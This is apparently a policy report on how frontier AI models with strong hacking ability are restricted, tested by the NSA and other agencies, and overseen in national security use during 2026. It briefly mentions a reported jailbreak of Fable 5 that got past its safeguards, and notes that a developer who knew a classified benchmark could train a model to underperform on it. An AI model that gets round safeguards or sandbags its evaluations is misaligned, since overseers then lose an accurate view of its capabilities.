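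The harm is greater for defenders who are left out. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that his company's approach would reach users such as local water utilities. A utility that serves one small town has few security staff and would gain a great deal from such a tool, but it would not meet a standard based on harm to 100 million people.

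### Who watches the selection

Customers are accountable to the company, which can usually learn what they did, demand an explanation and withdraw the model. This is a stronger check than Baltimore's judges had on phone trackers.

The company itself has to explain much less. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded organisations have. Anthropic's answers have improved since April. In an October version of its programme rules, it listed the reasons it might refuse an organisation, including work that is not mainly defensive, an identity it cannot confirm, or a risk that a government could compel access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since they might pass on the capability or use it for something else.

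But an applicant who thinks Anthropic applied these criteria wrongly cannot appeal to anyone else. It can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and use the public models in the meantime. One reason not to offer more is that companies ordinarily choose their own customers. Another is that impostors could learn how to pass from detailed explanations of refusals. An independent reviewer could avoid that risk by examining disputed cases in private. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but it did not propose one to hear appeals.

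The organisations chosen first have also kept their advantage. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the Specialized Access tier in October without new approval for current models, while newcomers face a detailed review with no deadline. The earlier members had met Anthropic's security requirements, and some had months of experience with the model. Even so, a choice Anthropic made privately in the spring still affects who can use its least restricted tools.

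The US government helps review the top tier, which is the main outside check on selection. It brings knowledge of threats that a company may lack, but its role gives one government influence over which foreign hospitals, banks and power companies can use the tools. US agencies also want to use the models. Axios reported in April that the NSA was testing Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If an intelligence agency runs a model on a classified network, the company's staff usually cannot see its requests, so they cannot do the monitoring that justifies the system of tiers. Only the agency's inspector general, the courts or Congress can then check how it uses the model.

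## What happens when a spy agency both tests and uses unreleased AI models?

In 2026 the NSA became the US government's main judge of how well AI models can hack and was also one of the first organisations to use those models. Its staff tried Anthropic's Mythos models on American military networks and, according to press reports, used them to look for weaknesses in rival countries' networks. An executive order signed that June invites developers to show the government their most capable models before almost anyone else outside the company has them. No published rule stops the NSA from using a model for its own work while testing it.

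### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, develop a classified way to measure a model's hacking ability.
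2. **Threshold.** The NSA's director, after consulting CISA and White House officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. **Early access.** Developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model next.
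5. **Limit.** Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government gets a covered model before the public and before the banks and power companies that need it for defence. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes this as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that agencies will use the time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses.

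Testing is hard to separate from use when a spy agency does both, because a tester who wants to measure whether a model can break into a network has to let it try. Whether the exercise is a test depends on who owns the network and what happens to the flaws the model finds. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure, but leaves them to a framework that the government would design with the developers.

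The wording on the NSA's director is also loose. Read literally, it lets the director set the threshold but does not specify who decides whether a particular model passes it. Most readers assume the director does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one official both roles, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

The licensing clause prevents officials from citing this section as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

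### A framework few people could read

The government finished the framework by its August deadline and then declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

On 4 August officials showed the document to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The companies could not scan or photograph it, so they had to work from memory. Some of its contents leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the same day. The framework applied only to closed models, which users cannot download. The government would keep each model in a high-security environment during its review, limit which employees could access it and log everyone who did. Officials from several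 offices would take part. The definition of a covered model remained vague. One person told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that it amounted to "you know when you're making a new" frontier model.

The access logs are a safeguard because an investigator could use them to check whether someone had opened a model for an operation rather than a test. But outsiders do not know whether the framework forbids operational use or who outside the agencies may read the logs.

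Officials said the document was secret for national security reasons and because it was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. A columnist at Semafor took the second reason seriously and thought the government had little to hide yet because it had not worked out its methods. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of critics from the left and right wanted the document published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

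Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme worked. This distinction is sensible because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn from them which techniques worried the NSA. Publishing rules about who may use a model and for what carries neither risk. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

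### Civilian testers

The United States already had a civilian body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to major models before and after release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up too, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The tests also covered biological and chemical weapons, which the June order leaves out. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI could draw on a group of experts from several agencies, including the NSA.

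The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, the Congressional Research Service notes. CAISI and its predecessor still published some results, until officials reportedly told the centre to stop in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no public reason (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*).

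Britain gives the testing to its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. The institute cannot block a release, and it publishes many of its findings. It works with Britain's security agencies, including a cyber defence centre that is part of GCHQ, so it is not wholly separate from them. But it does not break into foreign networks, so it has no operational use for a flaw it discovers. It can test models only with the developers' consent, a weakness it shares with CAISI and the scheme under the June order.

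### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours in total helping to test its safeguards. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

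The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. It received evidence, mostly by word of mouth, about a user who had asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks.

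Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. But if Anthropic's description of the testing is accurate, the government had examined the safeguards for weeks and still acted three days after the release. Either the testers missed the technique, or other officials judged it more harshly than the testers had. A public account of the tests would have helped show which of these happened.

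On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls about three weeks after imposing them. DW reported that Anthropic had made several commitments in return, including looking for security problems proactively. The company has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

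### The request to OpenAI

While the controls on Anthropic were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

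OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. The company called the arrangement voluntary, but said it should not become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quoted two critics who described it as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said there had been informal licensing since Mythos, without consistent rules.

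OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so the delay was short and probably did the company little harm. The critics' description still fits, because OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best models and could not treat a request from the same government as an ordinary one.

### The NSA as a user

The directive also disrupted part of the government's own security work. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to the model. The agency's red teams, who attack American systems to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for chosen defenders. This is the only known interruption to the NSA's use of the model, and it was a side effect of a dispute about Anthropic's other customers.

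The red teams' work first became widely known through a misunderstanding. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos had got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Warner's remark shows that at least one overseer knew about the work, but also how easily a legislator can misunderstand a secret briefing, with few people able to correct the mistake.

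In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or borrowing a model to test classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the agency used or whether it had any unreleased ones. His remark fits a June memorandum in which the president told security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

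By then the NSA had used Mythos to test American defences, and officials told The New York Times that it was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model, though it was unclear whether they took part in active operations. The two newspapers' accounts are compatible, because finding a weakness in a foreign network is the first stage of breaking into it.

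Anthropic's engineers may see more of this use than a company normally sees on a classified network. Secrecy rules would still limit what they could tell their colleagues, let alone the public. Kosiba said people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, but he meant the agency's own staff.

### The December dispute over encryption

In early December the NSA and several technology companies warned that one or more important encryption methods were weaker than experts had believed. OpenAI and Anthropic then said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

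VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that the situation had been developing in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind code-breaking. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because some officials feared that China might steal the work.

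VandeHei also reported that the NSA sometimes slowed the release of models, and that the administration had privately "rejected or pulled back several models." He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, classify the decisions legally or identify who made them, and nobody has publicly confirmed his report. If the report is right, developers have been treating an officially voluntary review almost as a permit requirement.

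The same day, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering tighter controls. In The Jerusalem Post's version of the report, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources said people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA might also require a first look at any significant finding and limits on what commercial users could ask models to do. The sources said all three companies had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

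| | How the government acted | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control directive | About three weeks, less for some US users of Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | 13 days, from limited preview to public release |
| AI cryptography research | Request | From October at Anthropic; still in force in early December |
| "Several" unnamed models | Unknown | Unknown |

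OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that officials were right to decide who saw such work and when. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarised experts' objection that clearances would probably shut foreign researchers out of work they had written themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the American ones, so a long pause could cost the United States its lead.

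A short pause before publishing is easier to defend. Websites, banks and phone makers need time to replace weak encryption, and publishing a working attack before they have done so could be disastrous. That supports withholding the details until the repairs are well advanced, but not giving the NSA permanent first access to findings, because an agency that reads foreign communications would benefit from slow repairs.

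### The cryptographers' dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA has tried to manage outside research on codes before. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society sponsoring a conference on information theory. He warned that researchers who presented cryptography papers to foreigners might break arms export law. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the Senate intelligence committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. His letter still affected the conference that October. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented two of his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution.

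The following spring the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent. The order barred him from discussing his invention. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within two months. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund some of the work of Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA algorithm, in place of the civilian National Science Foundation. He refused because he feared the agency would control what he published.

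Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, gave public speeches warning that some research could harm the agency's work, and he asked academics to help find an answer. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. If an author and the agency disagreed, a five-member committee would advise them. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could still publish whatever the outcome. Davida dissented, arguing that the scheme was unnecessary and would damage research.

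Some researchers submitted their papers and others ignored the scheme. Academic cryptography kept growing and did the NSA less damage than the agency had feared. The danger may be greater now, because a mathematician's paper in 1981 rarely gave readers a working attack on the systems that protected banks, while an AI model might produce one within days.

The older scheme had protections that nobody has reported in the 2026 proposals. It covered finished papers rather than stopping research, it gave authors a way to pursue disagreements, and its designers published both their reasoning and a dissent. The administration made its requests to three companies privately, and they stayed secret for months. The scientists of 1981 could also ignore the NSA with few consequences, while an AI company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill to export has less freedom to do so.

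### Flaws to fix and flaws to use

The NSA has two jobs that conflict over what to do about software flaws. It protects American military and intelligence networks, so it wants to find flaws and have them repaired. It also collects foreign intelligence, and an unrepaired flaw in a widely used program can be valuable for that work. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots."

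Early access makes this conflict worse. An agency that had a model like Mythos Preview for 30 days could find many flaws before the makers of the affected programs could look for them. It could then report all of them or keep the most useful ones secret.

The NSA's history gives reasons for both hope and fear. In the 1970s it helped protect the DES cipher but pressed for a shorter key. Decades later it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and told the company only after losing control of its attack code. Hackers published the code in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The warning of December 2026 is more encouraging. The NSA told the public about weak encryption sooner than even the companies had expected, although it would have known that several of them had already found the problem.

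Under rules published in 2017, officials from several federal agencies weigh whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The June order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check flaws and coordinate repairs, but the order does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse what it finds while testing a model.

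The best defence of the NSA's position is that nobody else could do the job. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models and handle a crisis in encryption. The agency employs tens of thousands of people and has some highly classified tools. A civilian tester that had never broken into a well-defended network might badly underestimate what a model could do.

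The NSA's greater skill is a good reason for it to take part in testing, but a weaker reason for its director to set the threshold alone. It also doesn't explain why the agency should be free to use the models it tests. CAISI could already borrow NSA experts, and the British institute tests models' hacking ability from inside a civilian department. The gap in skill is also partly the government's choice, since it silenced its civilian testers while giving the NSA a larger role.

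### Contesting a classified decision

On paper, a developer that disagrees with the NSA about its model can decline to take part, but RUSI notes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." Like most executive orders, this one creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The export control law of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company would mostly have to rely on constitutional claims, and the government could argue that its evidence was too secret to disclose.

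Courts can block a public government decision against a named company. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the decision. But a developer privately asked to hold back a model has no formal decision to challenge, and it has good reasons not to annoy the people who asked.

Those further away have even less recourse. A hospital that does not become a trusted partner cannot learn which criteria it failed, because the government has published none. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could not see the evidence. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, publicly sets out when the AI Office may demand information from a developer or evaluate its model, and lets the office appoint independent experts to help, though some of the results may stay confidential.

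Members of Congress with the right clearances can ask to see the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that they consider whether testing should remain voluntary. But they would need technical help from outside the NSA to judge the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving that work to research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and take no money from AI developers. However, these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

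## Who checks how intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces mostly check themselves. The main laws on AI exempt national security, and in June 2026 President Trump withdrew the most detailed American rules for national security uses of AI. He had already dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and most members of the board that reviews counterterrorism programmes. When Anthropic tried to prohibit two uses of its models by contract, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors.

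### What the exemptions cover

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption, in Article 2(3), depends on the purpose the AI serves. A company that sells a chatbot to both hospitals and an army must meet the Act's requirements, but the army's own use of it is exempt. If police borrow an army's face recognition system to look for burglars, the Act covers that use.

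The exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act applies to any kind of organisation, including a contractor that runs software for a spy agency. Privacy International won part of its case against Britain's bulk data collection because private telecommunications companies had to hand over the data, which meant EU law applied. Article 2(3) makes that argument much harder to use for AI.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a looser exemption for intelligence work. Under Article 3(2), governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The same article excludes national defence altogether.

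In the United States, the White House budget office issued the civilian rules, M-25-21, in April 2025. Civilian agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and let people appeal its decisions. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems that involve intelligence, secret codes, weapons or the command of troops, are critical to a military or intelligence mission, or handle classified information. Ordinary payroll and personnel software does not count. GAO notes that the Defense Department also does not have to submit the list of AI uses that civilian agencies compile.

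There are good reasons for such exemptions. A public register of targeting software would help the people being targeted, and EU countries never gave the EU authority over their intelligence agencies. Other law still applies, including the laws of war, surveillance statutes and the European Convention on Human Rights. But most of that law predates modern AI and does not require anyone to test a model or record its errors. An exemption creates an oversight gap when no equivalent rule replaces the civilian one.

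### Two presidential memoranda

President Biden tried to provide equivalent rules in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) required every federal use of AI to follow either the civilian guidance or the framework itself. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They also had to keep people involved in the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other sensitive uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, required a risk assessment, realistic testing and supervision by trained staff.

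The framework was an instruction from a president to his own staff, so no court could enforce it, and officials could waive some of its requirements. It helped outsiders mainly because the list was public, so a legislator or an employee who learned what an agency was doing could compare it with what the government had promised.

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

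| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A detailed public list | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risky uses | Extra checks for named "high-impact" uses | Testing for all systems, with details to follow |
| Who answers for AI use | Agency heads, AI officers and internal oversight staff | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
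| Exceptions | Waivers of some safety practices | Waivers to keep working with a banned vendor |
| Classified annex | Yes | Yes, due within 90 days |
| Right to sue | None | None |

Reactions differed on how much had changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC objected that agencies had lost concrete instructions on how to protect people's rights. EPIC also pointed out that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects foreigners living in the United States. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a more favourable view. In Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it welcomed the plans to update military policies and hire technical experts.

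*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found more continuity than change, because both Biden and Trump wanted people to remain responsible for what AI does. He doubted whether anyone would trust the Trump White House to carry out such a policy.

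Horowitz is right about the principle, but EPIC has the better argument about the details. A ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law. The 2024 list also prohibited some uses that might otherwise have been legal, and it set out what agencies had to do before using a risky system.

### The missing policy

Trump cancelled the old framework immediately but gave officials until 3 September to write a new governance policy. For those three months, only the agencies' internal policies and older law governed national security systems. The same deadline applied to the classified annex and to a revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

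The government does not appear to have published either the governance policy or the revised directive. It may have issued them privately, since the White House memorandum does not require publication, or it may be late in issuing them. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that the department's AI policy and its plan for adopting AI were overdue. Congress may know more than the public about the weapons directive, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing it.

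The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come largely from the departments that run such systems, were assigned to write the governance policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how the committee works and makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems. The NSA therefore has a part in governing new models that it already tests and uses. Nobody else knows the systems as well, but if the policy stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those who wrote it made the rules too easy for themselves.

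### Accountability within the chain of command

Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for keeping AI use within the law. This is useful because an officer cannot blame the software for a bad strike, and those in charge have a reason to ask how well a tool works before using it.

It is still narrower than accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires a forum that can learn the facts and impose consequences. A commander answers to a superior, who eventually answers to the president. The White House argues that the chain continues from the president to the voters, but voters cannot judge uses of AI they know nothing about.

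Evidence from the Pentagon also suggests that internal rules need more staff to carry them out. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

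The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, which are not binding. But the office that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the recommendation to fix this but had not carried it out by 22 October.

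The department's chief AI officer also now reports to a less senior official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the officer answered directly to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, and has since answered to the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary said the change would speed up adoption. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to the country than "imperfect alignment".

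AI is also changing the reports Congress receives. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary, said that staff could load their papers into a model and draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so faster drafting could mean fewer late reports. But fewer people inside the department may then work through the underlying facts. Between 2006 and 2008 the NSA gave the surveillance court inaccurate accounts of its phone records system, and in 2009 it explained that no single person had fully understood the system.

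### Overseers after the dismissals

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little value in the NSA's phone records programme. That left one member, too few for the board to vote on new projects or reports. Two of the three sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court let them stand.

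Restoring the board would fill only part of the gap, because the law limits it to counterterrorism. The board could examine an AI system that chose names for a terrorist watch list, but not one that looked for flaws in Chinese networks.

Trump also dismissed about seventeen inspectors general that month, including the Defense Department's. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors general because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

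One argument for letting presidents choose these officials is that they work in the executive branch and their findings can badly damage an administration. President Reagan also removed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some. The offices kept working after the 2025 dismissals. That December, the Defense Department's inspector general published a critical report on Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app to discuss air strikes. It is harder to measure how often inspectors general decide not to open an inquiry because they know how easily a president can dismiss them.

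### The Senate's intelligence bill

The Senate's intelligence committee has proposed several new duties in its authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains eleven sections on AI. The most important for oversight are these:

- **Section 702** would make the director of national intelligence report on how the agencies use AI in "the lethal targeting cycle" and issue policies to reduce the risks.
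- **Section 703** would require guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and a review of how the agencies control the information such agents can reach.
- **Section 705** would require recurring reports on "any novel use of AI technology in advance of that technology's deployment".
- **Section 706** would require labels on AI output that helps to develop or inform lethal targeting.
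- **Section 710** would have the NSA's director assess whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose can deal with flaws in AI.

Project Maven exposed the lack of any law requiring notice of new software, a problem that Section 705 addresses. A report before deployment would let the intelligence committees ask about a tool's error rate while its designers could still change the tool.

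The committee's explanation leaves open what counts as "novel", so an agency might regard a better model in an existing program as a routine upgrade, even if it could do far more. The duty would cover only the intelligence agencies, so a combat command could still adopt a new targeting tool without such a report. In a passage on space, the committee complains that barriers between secret military and intelligence programs impede oversight, but the AI sections of its report do not remove those barriers.

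Section 710 has a different weakness, because the NSA helps to run the process that its director would be assessing.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate's calendar on 20 May and was still awaiting a vote when the committee published its explanation on 5 August. In most recent years Congress has passed the intelligence bill as part of a larger one, which gives negotiators a chance to drop or weaken individual sections.

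### Anthropic's two refusals

If no statute sets limits, a vendor can write its own into a contract. Anthropic, which had signed a Pentagon agreement in July 2025, relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. These covered "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion.

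In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

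The Pentagon used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude in its systems presented a risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it was considering another appeal.

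The 2018 law describes supply chain risk mainly in terms of sabotage, hidden functions and stolen data, so it fits poorly with a supplier that openly refused two uses. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the term's meaning and left contractors less certain of their position. CCIA represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. Its concern is still reasonable, because a vendor that wants to negotiate safety terms must now consider that it could lose more than one contract.

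NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for purposes including testing and "mission-critical applications", but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Such an exception could cover the NSA's use of Anthropic's models.

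### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, within the law. Anthropic's managers are unelected and can change their minds or sell the company, and a commander cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might switch off. Pentagon officials also said they did not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement, so in their view the company was demanding a veto over things the military did not intend to do.

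Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that AI could combine records of Americans' movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance would not prevent this, because agencies can legally buy those records without a warrant.

The NSA's bulk collection of phone records supports Anthropic's position on the meaning of "lawful". A contract for "any lawful use" would have covered that programme from 2006 until 2015, when an appeals court rejected the government's reading of Section 215. The Pentagon's promise would be more reassuring if outsiders could see how its lawyers interpret the law.

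The term "autonomous weapon" is no more settled. Directive 3000.09 defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions need an update because people on different sides of the debate use the term differently. If a contract forbids "lethal autonomous warfare" without a shared definition, the parties are likely to dispute the first difficult case.

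A vendor is also a poor substitute for a legislature because the government can replace it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. After Google left Project Maven, another contractor continued the work. Once a model is running on a classified network, the vendor may not be able to see whether the government is keeping to the contract.

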